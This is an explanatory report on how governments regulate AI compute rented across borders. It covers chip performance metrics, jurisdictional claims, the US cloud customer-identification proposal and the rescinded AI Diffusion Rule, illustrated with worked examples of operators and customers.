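# Governance of data centres and cloud computing that serve domestic and foreign customers

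## How computing power is rented across borders and who can regulate it

Cloud computing means renting out computers over a network. Customers pay by the hour or month for processing power, storage or network capacity on machines in a data centre, which may be in another country. When customers rent only this capacity and choose what software to run on it, the service is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Governments have recently taken a particular interest in data centres full of AI chips, which are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. They are interested because companies need thousands of these chips to build and run the most capable AI models.

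Data centres that serve foreign customers are hard to govern because renting lets a customer use a chip without possessing it. Export controls developed around shipments, whose contents and recipients officials can check, but a rented chip stays where it is. According to National Law Review (2026), by the mid-2020s companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips but appeared able to rent time on them elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had entered lists of the ten largest importers. The import figures are an imprecise measure of renting because, on the same account, smugglers probably moved some of the hardware on to China. Governments also cannot simply treat a whole data centre as suspect, because the same racks may serve a local hospital.

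Much of the demand for renting computing power across borders is ordinary. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports University of Oxford research that found AI data centres in 33 countries. A university or firm in any other country has to rent from abroad or go without.

### What the building contains

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines useful terms for describing computing infrastructure. An AI accelerator is an individual chip. A node is a single computer, which may hold several accelerators. A cluster is a group of nodes linked so that they can work on one job, and a data centre is the facility that houses clusters and supplies them with power, cooling and connections. NVIDIA's datasheet for its H100, a widely used AI chip, lists servers with four or eight H100s and a maximum draw of 700 watts per chip. A thousand H100s therefore fill 125 eight-chip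 servers and can draw 700 kilowatts, excluding the power needed for cooling.

A provider can rent out anything from an entire cluster to part of a single chip. One customer may have exclusive use of a cluster for months, or several may take a few servers each, with software and network controls keeping their work separate. An H100 chip can be split into as many as seven instances with 10 gigabytes of memory each, so seven customers could in principle use it at once. This matters to regulators because a dedicated cluster has one tenant, named on a long contract (although the tenant may sublet), whereas the users of a shared cluster can change within the hour.

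### From the landowner to the last user

Several companies may be involved in supplying computing power to the person who ultimately benefits from it. A landowner leases out the site. An operator runs the building, including its power, cooling and guards. A cloud provider rents out the computing power over the network, whether or not it owns the building. A reseller buys capacity from the provider and sells it to its own customers. The customer runs software on the chips, sometimes for someone else, as when a start-up trains a model for a paying client.

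One company often fills several of these roles. The largest cloud companies build, own and rent out data centres, and some AI firms run data centres only for their own use. Heim and colleagues count these AI firms as compute providers too, so that a company cannot escape a rule by describing its computing as internal. They exclude services that offer access to a finished model, because a chatbot's user cannot choose what software the chips run.

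Each company in the chain normally has contracts only with the companies directly before and after it. The provider has a contract with the reseller but not with the reseller's customers, and the start-up's client has no account with any company that owns the chips. Any rule that puts a duty on one company in the chain therefore depends on that company asking those it contracts with about parties it has never dealt with.

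### Training a model and running it

In training, a model learns from a very large body of data, usually in one long job on many chips at once. A developer may then refine the trained model on a smaller set of data, which is called fine-tuning. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, classify an image or write code, is called inference. The same chips can do all three. A customer who rents a cluster for a month might use it for one big training run, a dozen small ones or serving a model to the public, and the invoice could be identical in each case.

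Training a model and running it differ in scale and timing, and both differences matter to a regulator. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant load, with little outside network traffic. They noted that the technology of the time required those chips to be close together, so few sites could host such a run. When training ends, the owner has a file of learned numbers, the model's weights, and can copy it to another country in an afternoon. A host government that wants a say over training therefore has to exercise it before or during the run. Running a model has no fixed end, and each copy needs less computing than a large training run. The total computing required grows with the number of copies in use and the speed at which they work, and the owner can spread those copies over many places.

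*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of AI chips in public clouds that sorted countries into a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to deploy it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Customers who only want to run a model have some choice over where it runs. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Amazon's and Google's cloud services let customers restrict the work to particular regions, and the AI company Anthropic offers a setting that keeps it in the United States or lets it run globally.

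### Measuring a chip and measuring a job

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers conventionally count this as two operations. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. The results for all the processing units on the chip are added up, and if the total differs by bit length, the highest is used.

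NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the faster of two versions of its H100 chip. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the calculation when many of the numbers are zero. The rule uses the figure without sparsity, which is half as large, at 989.5 trillion. The datasheet already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so the formula's factor of 2 is not applied again, and the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Using the advertised figure would give double the correct answer. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. The slower version of the H100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, has a TPP of about 12,104.

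A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to place a data-centre chip in the most strictly controlled class of the 2023 rule. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, so 1,000 of the faster H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000. The US rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 has an aggregate TPP threshold of 12,000,000.

TPP describes how fast hardware could work. Engineers measure the work a job took in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. A thousand H100s working at their 16-bit peak for 30 days would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No real job keeps every chip at its peak, and at 40 per cent of peak the total would be about 1.0 × 10²⁴. Four hundred chips working at the same rate would reach that total in 75 days.

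The two measures therefore apply to different customers. If a limit on aggregate TPP lies between the two clusters, it applies to the larger one from the first minute and never to the smaller one, however long the smaller one runs. A limit in FLOP treats the two jobs alike, but it can be applied only once someone has added up the hours or estimated them in advance. Regulators use FLOP mainly for compute thresholds, the amounts of computing above which a developer or provider has to report or take some other step.

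### Five facts that give a state a claim

A state can regulate a rental of computing power only if it has some connection to the rental. That connection can come from where the data centre stands, where the provider has its headquarters, where the chip's technology comes from, who the customer is, or where the finished model is sold.

Location is the most familiar basis for regulating a data centre. International law recognises a territorial principle, which Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, describe as authority over conduct that takes place in a state's territory or has substantial effects there. This principle lets the host country regulate a data centre regardless of who owns it. The European Union, for instance, requires the owners and operators of data centres with 500 kilowatts or more of installed computing equipment to report on their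 energy use. A thousand H100 chips would exceed that threshold on their own. The host country can also enforce its rules most directly, because its inspectors can visit the site.

The provider's home state relies on the nationality principle, under which a government may direct its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. To gauge how far this principle might reach, Richardson and colleagues surveyed 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using public sources up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but 48 per cent when measured by investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, their share by value was 56 per cent. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of all projects, or 5 per cent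 by value.

Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are rough. The survey uses money as a proxy for computing capacity, probably undercounts Chinese projects, and identified no operator for 53 per cent of projects. It also uses "operator" for both the company that runs the building and the company that sells the cloud service. These can be firms from different countries, and only the cloud seller has the customer's account. Still, only a very large error would overturn the main finding that a government can pay to have a data centre on its own territory and the company running it can also be subject to US authority.

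The origin of a chip's technology is a third basis for claiming authority to regulate, and it puts the United States in an unusual position. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover exports of civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. Their "foreign direct product rule" extends US control to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule's version for advanced computing. A chip made in Asia and sold to an Asian operator can therefore remain subject to US law for as long as it is in use, and the host country can do little about this except buy other chips.

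The customer's identity can matter to two governments for opposite reasons. One may want to deny computing power to certain foreigners. The US rule of November 2026 does this to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. These are called "restricted companies" here. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop them from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The customer's own government, meanwhile, has authority over the company as its national and may well want it to succeed.

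Finally, a state can regulate the market for the finished model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that developers can build a general-purpose model in one country and move it to others with trivial effort, though the laws on training or deploying it may differ between countries. The paper's example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over whether the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, should apply to US providers of language models. A state with no data centres, cloud companies or chip industry can still set conditions for selling models to its residents, but it cannot easily learn how a model was trained, because the records are in another country.

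*Beyond Training* cites a scheme with three levels of "compute sovereignty": territory, the provider's nationality and the chip vendor's nationality. The scheme explains well who controls the infrastructure, but it leaves out the customer and the market, which much recent regulation depends on.

### One operator and four customers

Suppose an operator in a country other than the United States or China runs a data centre full of H100s, the faster version, and rents them directly to four customers, so it is also the cloud provider.

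| Customer | H100 chips | Aggregate TPP | On the operator's books | Missing from the books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic hospital group | Any number | Depends on number | A local institution | What it computes |
| Locally incorporated subsidiary of a Beijing company | 1,000 | 15,832,000 | A local company with a local address | Possibly the parent in Beijing |
| Singapore reseller | 300 | 4,749,600 | A Singapore company | The names of its customers |
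| Start-up training a model for a Chinese company | 400 | 6,332,800 | The start-up | The client |

As many as five authorities could regulate the start-up's rental of 400 chips. The host country can regulate it because the chips are on its soil. If the operator belongs to a foreign group, the group's home state can give orders to the parent company. The United States has a claim through the technology in the chips, even if none of the parties is an American company, and takes an interest in the start-up because it is Chinese. China can instruct the start-up as one of its own companies. If the start-up then sells the model in the EU, European law applies to the sale.

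Having no account does little to keep the Chinese company outside US control. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the control covers access through an intermediary as well as direct access, and that it can apply to a foreign owner or operator that changes the use of chips it installed long before. Even the hospital's rental is subject to regulation by both the host state and the United States, although neither is likely to object to it.

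Moving the start-up's job to the operator's sister site across the border would change the host country but leave the other four facts as they were. A promise to keep computing in a particular region, which customers often ask for, therefore settles less about who can regulate the job than it seems to. A government with a claim to jurisdiction may also lack control. Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a government can compel access to data or restrict the use of chips depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and the international agreements in force.

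### What the provider knows

All five claims lean at some point on information, and the provider has only some of it. Heim and colleagues interviewed providers and read their privacy policies to find out what they collect. A provider normally has the account holder's name, billing address and payment details, along with the internet addresses from which people log in. It also knows which hardware the customer ordered and for how many hours. It does not normally see the customer's code or data, and the large providers design their services so that they cannot. (What a provider might infer from power consumption or network traffic, without reading any content, is a matter for the proposals on monitoring AI training.)

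Customers can falsify much of what they say about themselves, but Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing record of hardware and hours. So the operator can be nearly certain that its second customer used 1,000 chips all month, but much less certain who that customer is. The operator may discover the parent company in Beijing if it asks for ownership documents and checks them. The Singapore start-up that resells time on 300 chips may have unremarkable owners, and documents about them will not show who bought that time. That information is in a contract the operator has never seen.

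Banks handle similar cases through "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning a report on who ultimately owns or controls a client. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could do the same, and they consider the burden tolerable because few customers can train the most advanced models. That is reasonable for clusters of tens of thousands of chips. But the reseller has only 300 chips and the start-up 400, so a provider that reserved its closest scrutiny for frontier customers would have no reason to investigate either one closely.

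## The US proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and those customers' owners before opening an account. The proposal began as a measure against hackers, and the clauses about AI were added later. As of December 2026, the Department has not issued a final rule and does not appear to have withdrawn the proposal.

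### From hackers to AI training

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It responded to a complaint that foreign hackers rent American servers, use them for attacks and move to new ones before investigators can catch up. Some rent through a foreign reseller that never recorded their names, so a court order doesn't reveal who they are. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. It also let the Secretary restrict the accounts of foreigners linked to hacking.

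Commerce asked for comments in September 2021, received 21 and took more than two years to publish a draft. In the meantime, the Biden administration told the government to carry out the order in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024). On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Besides creating a reporting duty for owners of large clusters, it instructed Commerce to make cloud providers report foreigners who trained large AI models with potential uses in hacking, and to make the providers require their foreign resellers to verify customers too.

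The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft of 29 January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), implements both orders, whose aims call for rather different information. Investigators tracing a hacker need a name and a payment trail for a cheap server rented for an afternoon, while learning of a large training run requires information about a few customers with enormous bills. The identity checks have no minimum size, so they apply in both cases.

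### Who would have to comply

The duties apply to any "US person" that offers IaaS. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law (with their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. American resellers count as providers themselves. Commerce also defined the service broadly, to include free trials, shares of a machine, whole machines for a single client, and proxy services, which relay a user's traffic through another computer. The definition excludes selling domain names, because the seller supplies no computing.

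The proposal also excludes foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Commenters had argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond Order 13984, and Commerce agreed. An American company that runs a foreign site as a branch would have to identify its customers there, but not if it runs the site through a local subsidiary. The exception is a subsidiary that resells capacity from an account with its parent, which would seem to make it a foreign reseller. The proposal therefore applies mainly to foreigners who rent from companies in the United States, and much less to capacity that American companies build elsewhere.

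### What the provider would have to ask

Each provider would write a customer identification programme suited to its size, products and risks. The provider would first have to establish whether the customer and all its "beneficial owners" are US persons. If they are, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account. A beneficial owner is an individual who either exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. If five people own a fifth each, none of them meets the ownership test, and the provider would have to work out who exercises substantial control. Commerce asked the public what "substantial control" should mean.

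If the customer or any beneficial owner is foreign, the provider would collect names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, the means and source of payment, and where the customer will use the service. It would also log the IP addresses used to access or administer the account, with dates and times. Corporate customers would state where they are organised and name their beneficial owners. Commerce left out passport and other national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome.

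The provider then has to verify these details, through documents or by other means, until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It must decide in advance when it will refuse an account, what a customer may do while checks continue, and when it will close an account if the checks fail. It must keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

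A provider has to check Americans too, because it does not know which customers are American until it asks, and a foreign hacker has an obvious reason to claim to be one. The draft therefore requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who says they are a US person. Under Commerce's explanatory text, providers would collect the basic data from every prospective customer, but the draft regulation requires the full list only from foreign customers and does not specify what an American must show. Either way, providers would hold extra information about Americans, whom the rule does not target. Commerce asked whether it should require providers to delete the data securely once they establish that only US persons own and use an account.

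### Resellers, certificates and exemptions

A provider could supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification programme of the same standard. If Commerce asked for the reseller's written programme, the provider would have ten days to submit it. If the provider learned that the reseller was not carrying out the programme and had not fixed the problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. The United States would thus regulate foreign resellers indirectly, through their supply contracts.

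Every year the provider would certify its own programme and those of its foreign resellers. The certificate would list the resellers, give the number of customers and account for each foreign customer whose identity remained unverified. It would also describe the tools the provider uses to detect hacking and large training runs. Commerce could then inspect a programme or request an audit. A violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

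Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they ran a programme to detect and stop abuse. Commerce would also consider whether they cooperated with police and shared threat data with other providers. The exemption makes some sense for preventing hacking, since a provider that watches for attacks may stop more of them than one that collects identity documents. But it fits badly with the AI clauses, because an exempt provider would still have to report large training runs by foreigners without having to establish which of its customers were foreign.

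### The power to bar people and countries

The Secretary could also order providers to refuse or restrict accounts. One kind of order would apply to particular foreign persons with a pattern of using American cloud services for hacking or selling them to hackers. The other would apply to everyone in a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people did either. Before choosing, the Secretary would consult other departments and weigh the harm to American providers and to legitimate business.

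The timetable is strange for a measure against people who change servers quickly. Under the draft regulation no provider has to act on an order until 180 days after the Secretary issues it, and the order lapses after 365 days unless the Secretary extends it. That leaves about half a year of actual restriction. (The explanatory text gives a different figure, with orders taking effect after 30 days.)

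### The report on training

The AI clause of the Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rule covers any deal with or on behalf of a foreign person that might lead to the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Those capabilities include finding software vulnerabilities, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and producing disinformation. Any good language model can write a convincing fraudulent email, so Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model.

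Commerce was to publish technical conditions later that would define "large". Order 14110 set a provisional test of more than 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days on 100,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak.

The provider would report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A report that started with a foreign reseller would have to reach Commerce within 30 days of the transaction, so a 29-day training run could finish first. The clause would not require the provider to wait for a response before training begins. The report would identify the customer, estimate the number of operations, and give the start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the developer protects the model's weights and any incident in the past four years in which someone obtained them without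 permission.

The duty arises when the provider has "knowledge", a term Commerce took from export control law. It covers both actual knowledge and awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if the provider consciously disregarded facts or avoided learning them, conduct that Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes as wilful blindness. A provider that rents out 100,000 chips for a month without asking questions would meet this standard, while one that asks, receives a plausible false answer and sees nothing to contradict it probably would not.

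Commerce gives examples to clarify the harder cases. An American company that invests in a foreign developer partly with cloud credits must report if it has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model. If a job starts too small to report but grows, the provider must report once it has reason to believe the model will qualify. If an American company trains a model for a foreign client on its own equipment in someone else's building, the company must report, not the building's owner.

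### What remains after January 2025

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He left his own Order 13984 in place.

| Part of the proposal | Order that called for it | Effect of the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by US providers and US resellers | 13984 | None |
| Exemptions for US providers | 13984 | None |
| Power to bar persons or jurisdictions | 13984 | None |
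| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 14110 | Instruction gone |
| Report on training by foreigners | 14110 | Instruction gone |

Commerce might still defend the checks by foreign resellers, because Order 13984 mentions verifying any foreign "sub-lessee". The training report would be much harder to justify, because Order 13984 does not deal with AI training.

None of this formally ended the proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026) covers work expected between November 2025 and October 2026. In the accompanying *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security names its three most important upcoming rules, which deal with AI export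 controls, copper tariffs and drones. The cloud proposal is not among them. It is most likely dormant, though its absence does not prove that Commerce has dropped it, because an agency can leave a rule it is still pursuing off a list of priorities. The Bureau has since turned to export controls, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes customer checks for foreign data centres in the rule of November 2026.

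### The four customers in Virginia

If the H100 data centre from the earlier example were in Virginia and Commerce's proposal were in force as written, the operator would be a US provider because it would be located in the United States, even if a foreign group owned it.

The hospital group would only have to show that it and its beneficial owners were US persons. If a founder living in Toronto still owned 30 per cent of it, the group would have to go through the full identification procedure.

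The Beijing company's subsidiary, with 1,000 chips, would now be an American corporation and so a US person. The rule would still cover it if it had a beneficial owner in China, meaning an individual who owned at least a quarter of it or controlled it. If the parent had thousands of small shareholders and the subsidiary's manager in Virginia claimed to be in charge, a careless operator could conclude that everyone involved was a US person. An operator that checked more carefully would learn about the Beijing parent but could still rent out the chips, since the proposal does not bar customers for being Chinese.

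The Singapore reseller would have to identify the people using its 300 chips. Their names would stay in the reseller's files, and the operator would normally receive only a description of the programme and some totals. This would still help investigators, who would know which company was supposed to have the names, though they might need Singapore's help to get them.

The operator would check the start-up with 400 chips and the start-up's owners. The Chinese client has no contract with the operator and no stake in the start-up, so the identity checks would miss it. The training report could in principle cover the job, because the start-up is training the model for a foreign person. But 400 chips at 40 per cent of peak would need 20 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the operator would have nothing to report.

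### What it would cost

Commerce estimated that the proposal would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with some one-off expenses spread over ten years. The low figure assumes 25 providers that sell directly to customers. The high figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although Commerce said most of them would probably not be affected. The estimate excludes foreign resellers' costs. Commerce could not put a value on the benefits, and even if it had, the wide range of costs would make the two hard to compare.

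The assumptions about single tasks are easier to judge. Commerce allowed an average of 20 minutes to identify and verify a customer and 20 minutes for a training report. Twenty minutes is plausible for verifying one person with a credit card but looks optimistic for a company owned through holding companies in three countries, the sort of customer the checks most need to get right. Commerce also made an error in estimating the government's own costs, which it put at $409,200. The figures it multiplied (500 notifications, two staff, ten hours each at $102.30 an hour) come to $1,023,000.

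### The objections

The objections Commerce answered in the draft come from the 21 comments it received in 2021. They predate the AI clauses, so they concern identity checks and bans, not the training report.

Most commenters expected the rule to be a burden, and many wanted to design their own checks, which Commerce largely allowed. It refused to exempt small companies, arguing that hackers could do harm through any provider. American resellers may adopt their supplier's programme by agreement, which should save them some money. Small providers would still find compliance harder than the four companies that Commerce says dominate the market, because a large company can spread the fixed costs over far more accounts.

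Commenters wanted assurance that the rule would be compatible with European and Californian data protection law. Commerce replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption, but it did not go through the data item by item. A European customer might reasonably want that done before handing over the names of its owners.

Some commenters predicted that bans on foreign users would send business to foreign providers. Identity checks could do the same on a smaller scale, because customers who dislike the checks can look for a foreign provider that does not require them.

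Other commenters thought the rule would fail because hackers know how to get past identity checks. A hacker might use stolen documents or pay someone else to open the account. Many commenters still supported the record-keeping duties, which they expected to capture a large part of the hacking done from rented servers. Records can help even when the name on an account is false, since payment details and internet addresses may link it to other accounts.

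Banks already have to identify their customers, and regulators are still changing the rules for the financial industry. According to Debevoise's *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026), US authorities proposed in 2026 to revise financial institutions' programmes against money laundering and to require customer identification by companies that issue payment stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. A cloud rule would probably need similar revision as customers found new ways to rent computing power. Cloud providers would also have less evidence about their customers than banks, which can examine a client's payments for signs of crime.

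California's bill SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters apply the same checks to domestic and foreign customers, so they would not have had to work out which customers were foreign first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

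## The AI Diffusion Rule: country limits and approved data-centre operators

With the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration tried to control how many advanced AI chips each country received and who ran them. BIS published the rule in January 2025, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and rescinded it in November 2026, so no company had to comply. Unlike the cloud proposal, which dealt with who rents computing power, the rule dealt mostly with who buys chips and where they install them. It built on a smaller programme for approving data-centre operators, which BIS had opened three months before it published the rule.

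### Approving an operator in advance

A validated end user is a buyer that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled items without a licence for each shipment. The programme originally covered buyers in China and India. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), effective 2 October 2024, opened the programme to data centres in every country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo.

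An operator that applied had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or exceptional circumstances prevented it, and describe any business or corporate ties with organisations on US sanctions and export blacklists. It also had to submit a security plan covering physical protection, staff access, cybersecurity and (for cloud providers) how it managed tenants' identities, and state how much computing each use would need. The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy would assess this information and the operator's relationships with US and foreign companies. The host country's government had to assure the US government that the technology would stay secure.

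Approval came with conditions. BIS's examples included barring anyone who worked for a blacklisted organisation and not supplying computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". The operator had to let US officials inspect its sites and records. Every six months, it had to report its stock of chips, how it was using them, who its customers were and what they used.

The US government would have learned more from these reports than from the cloud proposal, under which most customers' names stay in the provider's files. In the example of the four customers, BIS would have seen the Singapore reseller and the start-up on a list and could have asked about them. The reseller's own customers would have appeared only if the operator knew about them and described them. But operators did not have to join the programme, and BIS expected about ten applications. Operators that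 stayed out could still apply for ordinary licences.

### Three groups of countries

Existing controls required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also required one to send the chips to restricted companies in any country, such as the Beijing company's subsidiary. The Diffusion Rule extended the requirement to the whole world, then relaxed it for some countries and buyers.

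| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence needed for most buyers |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Licences up to a national cap |
| Barred | Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia | Licences normally refused |

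The exemption for favoured countries depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where its data centre was. A Polish company, for instance, could not use it for a data centre in Germany. Eligible buyers had to sign a certificate about what they would do with the chips.

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives the cap for each middle-group country as a total of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027. That is about 49,900 chips of the faster H100 version. BIS could raise the cap by up to 100 per cent if the country's government gave suitable security assurances. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would normally refuse further licences.

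The cap did not apply to operators with BIS approval, so it did not limit a country's total imports. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) warned companies without approval that they would be racing other importers in their country for the supply available under the cap.

Small orders needed no licence. A buyer in the middle group could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, in any number of shipments. The seller had to notify BIS before sending a shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more (about 202 chips), and the buyer had to certify that it had not already used up its allowance. Restricted companies could not use the exception.

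Suppose the operator with the four customers had been in a middle-group country. Its customers other than the hospital rent 1,700 chips with an aggregate TPP of 26,914,400, which exceeds the annual allowance by less than the TPP of one chip. The operator could have bought 1,699 chips in December and the last one in January. The certificate that Hogan Lovells describes requires a promise not to pass the chips to prohibited users, but not a list of tenants. BIS would therefore have received much less information about this operator than about an approved one, even though the operator had enough chips to serve the Beijing company's subsidiary and the start-up training a model for a Chinese client.

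### Universal and national operators

The Diffusion Rule split the approval programme in two. A "universal" validated end user had to be headquartered in the favoured group, and could build data centres anywhere outside the barred group under a single authorisation. It had to tell BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new site. A "national" validated end user came from the middle group and needed a separate authorisation for each country. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval.

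A national operator had a separate allowance in each country where it was authorised. The allowance started at 633 million TPP in early 2025, about 40,000 H100s, and rose each quarter to just over 5 billion in 2027, about 316,000 H100s. Hughes Hubbard & Reed point out that the 2027 allowance was more than six times the cap for the operator's entire country. The difference gave operators a strong reason to seek approval, but their governments first had to reach an arrangement with the United States. If either government later withdrew from the arrangement, BIS could revoke the approval.

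Both kinds of operator had to meet the conditions in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an annex to the export regulations. Its physical security rules banned windows in server areas and required the site to have either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Every year an outside assessor had to attest that the site met standards based on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security level for unclassified cloud services.

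Other conditions applied to the rest of the operator's business. An operator could not have ties to military end users, even through a joint research project, or depend on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips. It had to report investments and loans from the barred group, except for very small investments in companies listed on a favoured country's stock exchange. It also had to follow US restrictions on investing abroad as if it were an American company. Hughes Hubbard & Reed saw this as foreign companies voluntarily accepting US jurisdiction in exchange for chips.

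### Dividing 200,000 chips between countries

The rule limited where universal operators could place their computing power, measured by the aggregate TPP of the advanced chips that they, their parents and their subsidiaries owned. They could place no more than 25 per cent outside the favoured group of countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside it. Operators headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of their computing power there, while Japanese operators had no equivalent duty to keep chips in Japan.

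Suppose an American cloud company owns 200,000 of the faster H100s, with an aggregate TPP of 3,166,400,000. It could put 100,000 chips abroad, of which 50,000 could be outside the favoured group, with at most 14,000 in any one of those countries. It plans to divide them like this:

| Country | Group | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Favoured | 105,000 | 52.5% |
| Germany | Favoured | 30,000 | 15% |
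| Japan | Favoured | 20,000 | 10% |
| Malaysia | Middle | 20,000 | 10% |
| India | Middle | 15,000 | 7.5% |
| Brazil | Middle | 10,000 | 5% |

The plan puts 95,000 chips abroad and 45,000 in the middle group, so it meets the 50 per cent limit for chips abroad and the 25 per cent limit for the middle group. But Malaysia would be 6,000 chips over its limit and India would be 1,000 over. The company could put 4,000 of the excess chips in Brazil, which would then be at its limit, and the other 3,000 in Germany.

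Alternatively, it could keep the original plan and build more at home. For Malaysia's 20,000 chips to be 7 per cent of the company's total, that total would have to be about 285,700, so the company would need about 85,700 more chips in the United States. The percentage limits gave companies a reason to build at home, but they did not keep foreign sites small. A company with a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in one middle-group country, more than that country's entire cap for operators without approval.

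The shares could also change without any chip crossing a border. If the company adjusted its plan and later retired 20,000 American chips, the 14,000 chips would make up 7.8 per cent of those remaining. BIS's text forbids an operator to "transfer or install" more than the limit, so it is unclear whether this would be a breach.

These limits applied to where the chips were located, regardless of who used them. The percentages would be the same if the company rented all its chips in Malaysia to American customers, or its chips in Virginia to Malaysian customers.

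### Training a model for a foreign customer

The rule restricted customers mainly through a new licence requirement for exporting model weights. It applied to closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the favoured group. Weights produced abroad could also need a licence if the developer had trained the model on chips subject to US control.

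Open models were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the control would have relaxed each time someone published a stronger open model. A developer could judge for itself whether its model qualified for the exemption or ask BIS.

The control restricted cloud services as well as exports. For example, if a Singapore company had wanted to rent 100,000 H100s in Virginia for a month to train a closed model with 10²⁶ operations, an approved operator would have needed BIS's permission to accept the job. Although the chips were in the United States, the customer's headquarters were in the middle group of countries. Buyers using the certificate for favoured countries likewise agreed not to rent out their chips for such training.

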